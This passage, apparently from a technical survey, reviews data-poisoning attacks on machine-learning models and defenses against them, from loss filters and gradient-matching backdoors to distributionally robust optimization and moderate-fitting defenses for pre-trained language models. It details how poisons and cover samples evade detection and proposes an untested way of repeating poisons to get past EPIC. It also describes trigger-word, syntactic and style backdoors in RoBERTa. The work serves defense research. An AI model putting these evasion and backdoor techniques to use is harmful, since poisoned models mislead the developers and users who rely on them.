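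Some data sets were less vulnerable. An earlier version of the attack, without decoy parameters, had almost no effect on a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. The same three researchers had already proved that the two distance filters protect that data set at low poison rates. Min-max raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7% on all ten digits, despite the loss filter. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text classifiers are easier to attack because they have thousands of inputs and less clearly separated classes.

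The attacker also has to predict the defender's training accurately. The loss filter removed much of the attack's effect when the defender made a single pass through the data instead of finding the exact optimum, or used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss. The other four filters still failed. The logistic loss is cross-entropy for two classes, so the gradient bound may have helped in that test. But the loss filter also weakened the attack after a single pass with the hinge loss, so a wrong guess about the final model seems to be enough for the filter to catch the poisons. An attacker can allow for this by setting a stricter loss limit than the defender's.

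Stronger regularization, which keeps a model's weights small, did not reliably help. In attacks against the distance filter that measures in all directions, the error generally rose with regularization because the model became less able to fit both the clean data and the poisons. But stronger regularization also sometimes raised the poisons' losses enough for the loss filter to catch more of them.

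Koh and colleagues filtered the data once, whereas trimming alternates between filtering and refitting. If the poisons survive the first round, further rounds may increase the damage. The defender will have dropped the clean examples that fit the decoy model worst, and refitting without them moves the model closer to the decoy. Koh and colleagues did not design their attacks to exploit this, so their results may understate the danger. Starting from many small random groups of examples can make trimming work when a model has few inputs, but not for a spam filter with 5,116 word counts as inputs.

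A bounded loss might help more. If a defender could directly minimize the number of training mistakes, an attacker who controlled a share $\epsilon$ of the data could raise the training error by at most $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, or about 3 percentage points at $\epsilon=3\%$. The actual attacks raised test error by 17 to 21 points. The hinge loss has no upper limit, so a few poisoned examples can outweigh many clean ones. But minimizing mistakes directly is computationally hard, and bounded substitutes such as mean absolute error have local minima. Koh and colleagues raised the possibility that an attacker could steer training into these minima, but did not test it.

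These attackers choose both the inputs and the labels. The attack was much weaker when Koh and colleagues allowed only label changes. The poisons are lists of word counts that don't have to correspond to readable text, so a person might notice ones that the filters miss.

### Correctly labeled poisons with ordinary losses

Gradient-matching poisons can pass a loss filter even if the attacker doesn't design them to, because a network will probably fit a slightly altered, correctly labeled image of a dog about as well as any other dog image. Geiping et al.'s attack also gives the attacker no reason to raise the loss, because the cosine similarity it optimizes doesn't depend on the gradient's length.

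Yang and colleagues tested whether trimming removes these poisons. They first identified the smallest set of poisons that made the attack succeed. During training, they then dropped CIFAR-10 images whose loss exceeded a cutoff of 1 or 2, meaning the model gave the label a probability below 37% or 14%. They also tried dropping the images with the least confident predictions. Both rules removed mostly clean images and left enough of the effective poisons for the attack to work. At different points in training, those poisons lay inside their own class, inside the target's class or on the boundary between them. Both rules also failed when the victim retrained only the last layer, although about 90% of the poisons were effective in that setting, compared with 8% in training from scratch.

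Noise-robust losses probably would not work much better, because they barely reduce the influence of examples that the model already fits well. However, Yang and colleagues did not test one.

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl et al., 2021) uses gradient matching to plant a backdoor. The attacker wants the model to classify images of one class, say dogs, as another, say cats, whenever they contain a small colored patch. The target gradient is therefore the average gradient of many patched dogs with the label "cat". The attacker perturbs real cat pictures until their gradient points in the same direction. The patch never appears in the training set.

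Two other parts of the attack matter for defenses that rely on the loss. First, the attacker poisons the cat pictures that have the largest gradients on a clean model. A low loss limits the gradient, so the model probably fits these pictures relatively badly, but every clean data set contains such pictures too. Second, the attacker retrains the surrogate on the current poisons four times during the 250 optimization steps. The finished poisons therefore work on a model that has already learned from them, when their losses are likely to be lower.

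With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a perturbation budget of 16, basic gradient matching succeeded 34% of the time. Retraining raised this to 59%, choosing images by gradient to 63%, and both together to 85%. Clean accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 92.3% without poisons. The attack still succeeded 25% of the time with 50 poisoned images, and 37% with 500 images and a budget of 8.

Souri and colleagues then ran the attack against anti-backdoor learning, which isolates the examples with the lowest losses and makes the model unlearn them.

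| Epochs of unlearning | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 92.3% | 85.3% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 70.7% |
| 10 | 86.9% | 68.4% |
| 15 | 82.3% | 64.1% |
| 20 | 64.6% | 59.5% |

The defense's developers had kept six other attacks at or below 13.4% at the same poison rate. Those attacks put a trigger into the training images, and a network can learn a trigger quickly. In Sleeper Agent, each image has its own faint perturbation, so the poisons have no obvious shared pattern that would make their losses fall together. Souri and colleagues do not report how many poisons the defense isolated, but the steep drop in accuracy suggests that the model was mostly unlearning clean images. The defense failed even though they had not adapted the attack to it.

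Other changes to training also involved a trade-off. Clipping gradients and adding noise lowered the attack's success rate to 13%, but clean accuracy fell to 70%. Adversarial training with a budget of 4 left the success rate at 53% and accuracy at 89%. Blending pairs of images kept accuracy at 91%, but the attack still succeeded 70% of the time.

### Cover samples and weaker triggers

An attacker who puts a trigger in the training data has to keep the poisons' losses from falling too fast. One way is to add cover samples, which are images that contain the trigger but are correctly labeled. Cover samples defeated anti-backdoor learning in tests by Guo and colleagues. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) developed the technique in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* to defeat a different kind of defense, which looks for poisons as a separate cluster in the network's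 features.

A simple calculation shows why it also works against defenses that look for low losses. Suppose the training set contains $n_p$ poisons and $n_c$ cover samples, and that nothing except the label distinguishes a poisoned cat from a cat used as a cover sample. Until the network memorizes individual images, the best it can do is predict the attacker's class with probability $n_p/(n_p+n_c)$, which gives each poison a loss of

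$$L=\log\frac{n_p+n_c}{n_p}$$

The loss is 0.69 with equal numbers of cover and poison samples, and 1.10 with two cover samples per poison. Both are above anti-backdoor learning's threshold of 0.5, and many clean images probably have similar losses early in training.

Cover samples also weaken the backdoor, since the trigger no longer reliably predicts the attacker's class. Qi and colleagues compensate by using different triggers in training and at test time. For example, the training images may contain only parts of a picture that the attacker later blends over the whole test image. The full picture gives stronger evidence for the attacker's class than anything in the training set.

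A weaker trigger, such as a fainter or smaller pattern, has a similar effect on the losses. It leaves more of the original image visible, including features of the original class, so the network takes longer to fit the attacker's label. The attacker could in principle adjust the trigger until the losses of the poisoned and clean images overlap. Guo and colleagues consider this less reliable than adding cover samples, because finding the right trigger strength or number of poisons takes trial and error.

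Guo and colleagues tested several defenses on CIFAR-10 against an attack that uses a blended picture and cover samples, and the table shows their results. ASD, PIPD, ESTI and VaB all assume that poisons have low losses, and VaB isolates suspicious images on this basis after three epochs. EBD removes the images whose features change most when the defender distorts the images. DBD trains the features without labels and then looks for high losses. A defense that flagged images at random would flag the same share of poisons as of clean images.

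| Defense | Poisons caught, 5% poisoned | Clean images flagged | Poisons caught, 0.3% poisoned | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-backdoor learning | 0% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| ASD | 39% | 51% | 33% | 50% |
| PIPD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ESTI | 30% | 9% | 99% | 12% |
| VaB | 5% | 25% | 8% | 45% |
| EBD | 29% | 27% | 21% | 19% |
| DBD | 97% | 47% | 100% | 50% |

Anti-backdoor learning, ASD and VaB detected poisons less well than random selection, so they tended to rate poisons as more likely to be clean than the clean images. DBD caught nearly all the poisons because it looks for the opposite pattern, but it also flagged about half of the clean data. An attacker who expects DBD can switch to a clean-label attack, which uses correctly labeled poisons. In one such attack with a 5% poison rate, DBD flagged only 30% of the poisons but 51% of the clean images.

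Backdoors concealed this way are less reliable. Against an undefended model on the ImageNette data set, the blended picture with cover samples succeeded 87% of the time at a 5% poison rate and 42% of the time at 0.3%. A visible patch succeeded at least 99% of the time at both rates.

Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that, in general, using more poisons makes such an attacker's backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. They repair a trained model by making its internal features as different as possible from those of a frozen copy, while keeping its predictions accurate on a small set of trusted images. This removed the backdoors from all six attacks they tested, including two by Qi and colleagues that leave some triggered images correctly labeled. The repair needed trusted images amounting to 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet, and it lowered accuracy by at most two percentage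 points. A defender with that much trusted data may therefore do better to repair the model after training than to use the loss to search for poisons.

### Using gradients and features as well

The loss reduces each example to a single number. Two images can have the same loss while their gradients point in opposite directions, so a defender can compare the gradients themselves. EPIC, the method of Yang and colleagues, does this by choosing a set $S$ of $k$ central examples, called medoids, that minimizes

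$$\sum_{i}\;\min_{j\in S}\;\lVert\nabla_\theta\ell_i-\nabla_\theta\ell_j\rVert$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Within each class, the defender drops any medoid with no other images assigned to it. To save computation, the defender compares only the gradients at the input to the last layer, which take little more work to compute than the losses.

A defense that looks for isolated gradients can succeed where trimming by loss fails, because the gradients of effective poisons become isolated during training even when their losses are normal. According to Yang and colleagues, a small perturbation can bring an image's gradient close to the target's only if the loss changes sharply near that image, which helps explain why so few poisons are effective.

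In training runs of 200 epochs, EPIC lowered the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. Sleeper Agent's success rate fell from 78.5% to 11.6%, and accuracy from 94.4% to 88.3%. When the victim retrained only the last layer, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 86% to 1% and accuracy did not fall. In training from scratch, the number of medoids controls the trade-off between attack success and accuracy. With 10% of the data as medoids, gradient matching had a success rate of 2.3% and accuracy was 92.5%, while with 30% the figures were 0.7% and 87.1%.

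The method also has a theorem that bounds how much dropping images can slow or worsen training compared with using the full data, under a condition on the shape of the loss. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the images the defender drops are the poisons.

Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defense, but they do not test an attack designed against it. They argue that an adaptive attacker would need effective poisons with similar gradients throughout training, and that optimizing for such poisons would take too much computation or weaken the attack. They leave open whether a careful choice of starting images would work.

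An easier approach might be to repeat poisons, as Koh and colleagues did. An attacker who can add images could find the few effective poisons and submit several copies of each with slight noise. The copies would have nearly the same gradient, so if EPIC chose one as a medoid, other images would be assigned to it and EPIC would keep it. Only about 40 of 500 gradient-matching poisons are effective, so the attacker could replace the rest with copies without using a larger share of the data. A defender could respond by searching for near-duplicates. The approach has not been tested on neural networks, where the copies might also change how the model trains.

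Koh and colleagues pointed to another gradient-based defense, Sever, which comes from robust statistics and removes examples whose gradients are outliers. They found its first results promising but wanted it tested against attacks before trusting it.

Guo and colleagues' defense, PGRL, uses features instead of the loss in both its label check and its distance check. Qi and colleagues designed their attack with cover samples against defenses that rely on distance between features, so it is a partly adaptive test of PGRL. At a low poison rate, the attack got past the distance check, but the label check caught most of the poisons.

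That attack was not designed to evade the label check. Guo and colleagues also tested seven existing attacks, but none was a gradient-matching attack such as Sleeper Agent, whose poisons have correct labels and no visible trigger. The label check would probably not reject such images, so the defense would depend on the distance check to detect them. Abad and colleagues found the same gap in the 183 papers they reviewed, which almost never tested a defense against an attacker who knew about it.

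## Why does optimizing for the worst case conflict with ignoring outliers?

An example can have a high loss because it is poisoned or because it is valid but rare. A hair-color classifier trained on many blond women and few blond men may have high losses on the men. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) gives high-loss examples more weight so that the model also works for groups that are scarce in the data, whereas trimming and noise-robust losses give those examples less weight.

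### The common forms of DRO

DRO minimizes the average loss on the worst distribution $Q$ in a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions close to the training data:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)$$

The choice of $\mathcal{U}$ determines which changes the model is trained to handle. One common choice lets $Q$ reweight the $N$ training examples as long as no example's weight $q_i$ exceeds $1/(\alpha N)$. The worst such reweighting puts all the weight on the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses, so the model minimizes the average loss on those. This average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. Replacing the maximum over $Q$ with a minimum over the same set gives the trimmed loss, which averages over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the lowest losses.

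The chi-square ball instead limits how far the weights may depart from equality overall:

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (Nq_i-1)^2\le\rho$$

The worst-case weights are then proportional to how far each loss exceeds a threshold, which depends on the radius $\rho$. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that both objectives protect groups that the developer can't identify. If every group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the average over the fraction $\alpha$ of the data with the highest losses. The chi-square objective is at least as high as that average if $\rho=\frac12(\frac1\alpha-1)^2$.

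Worst-group training requires a group label for each example and minimizes the highest average loss of any group. The Wasserstein ball allows $Q$ to move examples instead of reweighting them, as long as the average distance moved is at most $\rho$.

### Ten examples

Suppose a training set contains eight ordinary examples with a loss of 0.2 each, a rare but valid example with a loss of 1.5, and a poisoned example with a loss of 3.0. The table shows how much weight each example's gradient gets.

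| Objective | Each ordinary example | Rare example | Poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Worst fifth (CVaR) | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Chi-square ball, $\rho=1$ | 3.5% | 24% | 48% |
| Trimmed loss, dropping one example | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| Drop the highest loss, then take the worst fifth of the rest | 5.6% | 56% | 0% |

With $\rho=8$, the radius that corresponds to a smallest group of one fifth, the chi-square objective would put all the weight on the poison.

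The rule in the last row removes the poison and protects the rare example, but only because the poison has the higher loss. If their losses were swapped, the rule would drop the rare example and give the poison 56% of the weight, more than CVaR alone would. An attacker could cause this by keeping the poisons' losses moderate, as Koh and colleagues did.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and robust statistics both use the word "robust" but solve different problems. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Peter Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that cope with outliers. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024), robust statistics deals with contamination that occurs before training, whereas DRO prepares for a change in the data between training and use. The two approaches conflict,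 according to *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024), because a worst-case objective emphasizes large losses, while an optimistic objective, which uses the most favorable distribution in the set of distributions considered, suppresses them. A developer whose data include both poisoned examples and rare groups has both problems.

### DORO

Zhai and colleagues first showed how badly outliers affect DRO. They used COMPAS, a data set with 5,049 training records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Both CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply between epochs. After they removed the 1,000 records with the highest losses, in five rounds of 200, both methods became accurate and stable. Randomly flipping 20% of the remaining labels then harmed DRO far more than ordinary training.

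Their method, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), follows the rule in the last row of the table. At each training step:

1. The defender draws a batch and computes the loss of every example.
2. The defender ignores the fraction $\epsilon$ with the highest losses.
3. The defender computes the CVaR or chi-square objective on the rest and updates the model.

The defender can ignore an example in one step and use it in a later one, so DORO doesn't permanently delete data or require retraining from scratch.

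The theory assumes that a share $\epsilon$ of the training data comes from an arbitrary distribution and the rest from a clean distribution $P$. Let $\hat\theta$ be the exact minimizer of the DORO objective, and suppose the average squared loss on clean data is at most $\sigma^2$. For CVaR,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat\theta;P)-\min_\theta\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta;P)\;\le\;C_\alpha\,\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

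where $C_\alpha$ depends only on $\alpha$. Zhai and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this dependence on $\epsilon$ in general. Another theorem limits the average loss of the worst group on clean data to the larger of two quantities. One is three times the DORO objective on the contaminated data, and the other is

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}$$

With $\sigma=1$ and 1% contamination, this second quantity is about 1.5 if the smallest group makes up 20% of the data and about 30 if it makes up 1%. A guarantee for very small groups has to be weak, because a filter that ignores 1% of the data can ignore a group of that size entirely.

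Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS, CelebA (celebrity photographs, classified by whether the person has blond hair) and CivilComments (online comments, classified by whether they are toxic). The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

| Data | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square | Chi-square with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
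| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

DORO improved the worst group's accuracy in every comparison, though the gain for chi-square DRO on CelebA was well within the margin of error. The worst-case objectives lowered overall accuracy, which on CelebA was 95.0% after ordinary training and 82.2% with chi-square DORO.

Worst-group accuracy on CelebA peaked when DORO ignored 0.5% of each batch, then fell as it ignored more. The developers suspect that outliers make up about 0.5% of CelebA. DORO trains without group labels, but the developers used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings and the final model, and found no satisfactory way to choose without them.

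The outliers in these tests were natural or came from random label flips, so none were deliberate poisons. Like the guarantee for TRIM, DORO's theorems allow arbitrary contamination but cover only the exact minimizer and average losses. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same kind of filter to a Bayesian form of DRO and proves convergence, but that filter also relies on the assumption that bad data fit worst.

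### Tilted losses

A tilted loss can emphasize or suppress high-loss examples, depending on the sign of one parameter. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, proposed to replace the average loss with

$$\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{t\,\ell_i}\Big)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the average. It approaches the highest loss as $t$ goes to infinity and the lowest as $t$ goes to minus infinity. In a longer paper, *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021), they show that each example's gradient gets the weight

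$$w_i=\frac{e^{t\,\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,\ell_j}}$$

For positive $t$, the objective is a form of DRO that penalizes unequal weights instead of setting a hard limit on them.

In the ten-example data set, $t=1$ gives the poison 58% of the weight and the rare example 13%, up from 10% under ordinary training. With $t=-1$, the poison's share falls to 0.7%, but the rare example's share also falls, to 3.3%. No single value of $t$ can raise the rare example's weight and lower the poison's while the poison has the higher loss.

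A defender who has group labels can do both by tilting the loss at two levels, with a negative tilt within each group to suppress its outliers and a positive tilt between groups to emphasize the worst group. Suppose the poison belongs to the same group as the eight ordinary examples and the rare example forms its own group. With tilts of $-1$ within groups and $1$ between them, and groups weighted by size, the rare example gets 27% of the weight and the poison gets 0.6%. If the poison carries the rare group's label instead, the poison gets 11%.

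When each example's loss is convex, a positive tilt keeps the overall objective convex, but a negative tilt, like trimming, generally does not. Training can then settle in a poor local minimum where the model fits the poisoned examples well.

Later work makes tilting easier to use, but the defender still has to choose the sign. If the model trains on one example at a time, the logarithm and the exponential in the tilted loss cancel, leaving the ordinary loss. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) proposes a version for this setting, and in its experiments one parameter still controlled the trade-off between robustness and fairness. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) derives a way to choose the tilt from the data and tests it on simple classifiers with randomly generated outliers.

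### Outliers and the Wasserstein ball

The Wasserstein ball doesn't directly give high-loss examples more weight. For linear models with losses of limited steepness, such as the hinge and logistic losses, the objective reduces to the average loss plus a penalty on the model's weights:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i+\rho\,\zeta\,\lVert w\rVert$$

Here $\zeta$ is the maximum slope of the loss, and the formula covers changes to the inputs but not to the labels. Poisoned points keep their full weight in the average. A few distant poisoned points can also put the clean distribution outside the ball, since moving 1% of the data by 100 units gives an average distance of 1.

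Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, changed how the defender measures distance. Their version ignores the fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data that would be most costly to move, then applies the Wasserstein limit to the rest. It also considers only distributions whose variance is limited, because without some such assumption no method could tell an outlier from ordinary data. If the clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, the excess loss compared with the best model is at most proportional to

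$$L\,\big(\rho+\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}\big)$$

where $L$ measures how sharply the best model's loss changes with the data and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 1% contamination, $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ is about 0.3 for ten dimensions and 5.5 for the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image. The researchers prove that this dependence on $d$ is unavoidable in general, but it improves if the loss depends on only a few combinations of the inputs.

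In the main regression test, 10% of the points were corrupted by multiplying their inputs by 8 and their outputs by $-64$. The new method kept the excess loss low whenever the defender assumed at least the true share of outliers, while the error of ordinary Wasserstein DRO can grow without limit as such outliers become more extreme. The full guarantee requires the defender to know roughly how far the clean points may have moved, and either the share of outliers or the variance of the clean data.

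Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that this approach is better suited to outliers in the test data. They show that as $\rho$ approaches zero, the objective becomes a variant of CVaR that averages the *highest* $1-\varepsilon$ fraction of losses. In the ten-example data set with $\varepsilon=0.1$, this objective would drop an ordinary example and raise the poison's weight from 10% to 11%. The variance limit can still exclude distant outliers, which would explain why the method worked in the regression test. But it offers little protection against poisons close to the clean data.

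Their own method treats the two problems separately. The attacker may inspect the clean training data and replace any fraction $\epsilon$ of it. The defender uses the penalty above to prepare for later changes in the inputs. To estimate the part of the gradient that depends on the inputs, the defender uses an algorithm from robust statistics, which keeps the estimate close to what the clean data would give. The error in the final objective is at most proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, regardless of the number of dimensions, though more dimensions require more data.

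The guarantee covers linear models with convex losses, not neural networks. It also requires the clean inputs to have limited variance, and the proof counts clean examples with unusually large inputs among the bad ones. A small group with unusual inputs could therefore lose its influence even without an attack.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) repeated the regression test with 20% of the points corrupted. Ordinary Wasserstein DRO barely improved with more data, because the added data contained the same proportion of outliers. The method of Nietert and colleagues was less stable when the data had many dimensions or the outliers were only moderately far away. The paper's own method remained stable, and its theory requires only that less than half the data be corrupted. But the researchers tuned all the robust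 methods with a trimmed validation loss, which again assumes that outliers fit badly.

### What happens when rare groups and poisons occur together

*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for protecting rare groups on deliberately poisoned data. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, then trains a second on data in which the examples the first misclassified are repeated 50 or 100 times. GEORGE clusters the images by their features and applies worst-group training to the clusters. Neither method requires group labels in training.

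The researchers used CelebA, where blond men make up 0.9% of the images, and Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 bird pictures in which waterbirds on land backgrounds make up 1.2%. The attacker poisoned 1% of the data. To isolate the effect of the extra weight, they also ran a version of each method in which they manually excluded the poisons from the extra weighting.

| Method and data | Attack | Poisons given extra weight | Rarest group given extra weight | Attack success, poisons excluded | Attack success, method as designed |
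|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, CelebA | backdoor | 99.9% | 96.7% | 0.3% | 97.7% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | backdoor | 98.5% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 20.4% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | backdoor | 98.5% | 93.4% | 0.4% | 15.8% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | gradient matching | 100% | 96.2% | 13.3% | 20.0% |

On CelebA, JTT turned a backdoor that hardly worked into one that almost always worked. The gradient-matching result is much weaker evidence because it comes from three runs with five targets each, so the difference amounts to a single target.

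Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, mislabeled poisons have higher losses than any valid group. Suppose there are two classes, and a model gives the correct label an average probability of 95% in the group it classifies best. If an attacker flips the labels of images from that group, the flipped labels get an average of only 5%. A rare group whose correct labels get 30% has a lower loss than these poisons, so a method that emphasizes every loss above a threshold low enough to include the rare group will also emphasize the poisons.

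The researchers take this as evidence that loss can't separate the two, but the theorem favors DORO. If the poisons have the highest losses, ignoring the right number of top losses removes them first. The attacker can avoid this by flipping labels in a group that the model finds harder. In one CelebA test, the backdoor still succeeded 91.2% of the time when the poisons came from a group with an average loss of 0.79. The average for blond men, the rarest group, was 1.90. A loss of 0.79 means the model gives the correct label a probability of about 45%, so flipping the label gives a loss of about 0.6. Many of these poisons may therefore have had lower losses than the blond men, as in the swapped version of the ten-example data set.

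Poisoning defenses that discard outliers can harm rare groups. EPIC, which drops images with isolated gradients, removed images from the rarest group at about the same rate as poisoned images. On a tenth of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with EPIC, compared with 54.8% when the researchers prevented it from removing rare images. Overall accuracy was 94% in both cases, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the harm.

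Defenses for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by sending in updates, had similar effects. Taking the median of the updates lowered worst-group accuracy by 24 percentage points, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Discarding the most extreme values before averaging lowered worst-group accuracy by 46 points and overall accuracy by 11.

Combining the two kinds of method did not solve the problem. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues stopped JTT from repeating images that EPIC had flagged, reducing the attack's success rate to below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. With a perfect list of poisons, the same combination would have kept worst-group accuracy above 80%.

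### Information that can separate rare examples from poisons

Group labels help if the attacker can't put poisons in a small group. In the ten-example data set, if the poison belongs to the ordinary group, that group has an average loss of 0.51, so worst-group training puts all its weight on the rare example. But if the poison counts as a member of the rare group, it gets half the weight. In the Waterbirds backdoor test, the attacker put the label "waterbird" on pictures of landbirds on land. Grouping the images by label and background would have put these poisons with the real waterbirds on land, where they would have made up about 45% of the group. The group labels therefore have to come from someone who checks what the image shows.

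A defender can use a small trusted set to learn what valid examples look like, but the set has to include the rare groups. Guo and colleagues' defense uses ten verified images per class. If a defender picked ten blond people from CelebA at random, the sample would include no men about 54% of the time, and the defense might treat blond men as suspicious. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest a trusted set balanced by group, but warn that it may be hard to collect enough rare examples and keep poisons out.

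A defender can replace some of this checking with assumptions about the structure of the data, such as that clean inputs have limited variance or that poisons lie far from their class. These assumptions suit measurements with gross errors better than photographs with small perturbations. A clean-label poison with a small perturbation budget is so close to a valid image that it will usually satisfy any variance or distance limit that the image does.

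## Does limiting how closely a language model fits its data keep backdoors out?

A defender can also give every example its ordinary weight and limit how much the model changes during training. This suits language models because developers usually fine-tune a pre-trained model, which has already learned general patterns of language, by training it further on a smaller data set for a particular task. The model needs to change only a little to learn the task. If learning a trigger takes more change, the right limit would keep the backdoor out.

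Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, proposed defenses based on this idea. They assume the attacker publishes a poisoned data set but doesn't control the training, and the victim fine-tunes a clean pre-trained model on that data. They observed that the model first learns the main task from patterns that most examples share and largely ignores the trigger, a stage they call moderate fitting. In the later overfitting stage, it learns the trigger too.

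Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on SST-2, a set of sentences from movie reviews labeled positive or negative. The attacker had inserted meaningless trigger words such as "cf" and "mn" into some reviews. Accuracy rose before the attack success rate did. Early in training, the model's features for negative reviews with a trigger were nearly the same as those for other negative reviews. Later, the triggered reviews formed four separate clusters, one for each trigger word. Image networks trained from random parameters often learn the trigger first, but a pre-trained model starts with features that already help with the main task.

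### Three ways to limit the fit

Two of the defenses only change existing training settings. The defender either trains for one or two epochs instead of ten, or lowers the learning rate, in these tests from $2\times10^{-5}$ to as little as $5\times10^{-7}$.

The third defense reduces the number of ways in which the model can change. Developers already do this to save memory, most often with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each $d\times d$ weight matrix $W$ and learns a small update to it:

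$$W'=W+s\,BA$$

Here $B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix, $A$ is an $r \times d$ matrix, $s$ is a fixed scale, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$. With $d=768$ and $r=8$, the defender trains 12,288 numbers for each weight matrix instead of 589,824.

Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA did not defend well against backdoors. They argue that it limits the update to each matrix separately, so in a large model the updates can still add up to a complicated change. They also think adapters and prefix-tuning restrict the model too little. Adapters insert small trainable layers, and prefix-tuning adds trainable vectors to the input of each layer, but neither limits the rank of the changes.

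Their solution was a single bottleneck for the whole model. The defender lines up all the trainable numbers from LoRA, adapters or prefix-tuning in one long vector $V$, and generates that vector with a small network:

$$V=P_2\,h,\qquad h=\sigma(P_1E)$$

$E$ is a trainable vector, $P_1$ compresses it to a few numbers, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $P_2$ expands the result $h$ to the full length of $V$. The size of $h$, the bottleneck dimension, ranged from 1 to 256.

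The bottleneck restricts the model less than it seems to, because the defender also trains $P_2$. Since $P_2$ has at least one number for every entry of $V$, training could in principle reach any $V$ even with a bottleneck of 1. The bottleneck does affect how fast $V$ changes. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $V$, a plain gradient step on $P_2$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes $V$ by $-\eta\lVert h\rVert^2 g$. Shrinking the bottleneck from 32 to 4 makes that step about eight times smaller if the entries of $h$ stay the same size. A smaller bottleneck may therefore act partly as a lower learning rate. Zhu and colleagues kept the nominal learning rate fixed when they varied the bottleneck for LoRA and adapters, so their comparison can't separate the effect of slower training from that of a limit on what the model can fit.

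### Rare words are easy to keep out

The defense worked best against word triggers. With adapters on SST-2, shrinking the bottleneck from 32 to 4 lowered the attack success rate from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. That success rate is close to the classifier's error rate of about 6% on ordinary reviews, so little of the backdoor's effect can have remained. With LoRA and a bottleneck of 1, raising the poison rate from 2.5% to 12.5% increased the success rate only from 10.2% to 14.5%.

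Zhu and colleagues also tested four defenses that look for suspicious words or examples. ONION, which deletes words that make a text less fluent, held the success rate of word-trigger attacks to 10.2%, close to the 7.9% they got with their own bottleneck method. The other three defenses left the rate between 77% and 99%. But ONION relies on the trigger being an odd word. When the attacker instead rewrote reviews with an unusual sentence structure, the attack succeeded 86% of the time against ONION and 42% against the bottleneck.

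### Sentences, syntax and style

Even with a bottleneck of 1, the syntactic trigger had a high success rate, which rose from 42.1% at a 10% poison rate to 65.9% at 20%. On a set of news articles, training for fewer epochs or at a lower learning rate hardly weakened this trigger. Zhu and colleagues suggest that rewriting a text changes so much of it that the model learns the trigger easily.

They tested two more triggers on SST-2: adding a fixed sentence to the review and rewriting the review in the style of the Bible. The bottleneck rows in the table use LoRA, and the others use ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters.

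| Setting | Fixed sentence: attack success | Fixed sentence: clean accuracy | Biblical style: attack success | Biblical style: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck 32 | 100% | 94.6% | 86.0% | 94.7% |
| Bottleneck 4 | 98.4% | 94.0% | 61.5% | 94.0% |
| Bottleneck 1 | 42.2% | 92.8% | 60.9% | 91.4% |
| 10 epochs | 99.9% | 94.9% | 86.2% | 94.2% |
| 2 epochs | 87.0% | 93.0% | 72.2% | 94.0% |
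| 1 epoch | 35.2% | 90.8% | 61.8% | 93.8% |
| Learning rate $2\times10^{-5}$ | 100% | 94.8% | 86.2% | 94.2% |
| Learning rate $1\times10^{-6}$ | 94.1% | 93.0% | 61.2% | 93.3% |
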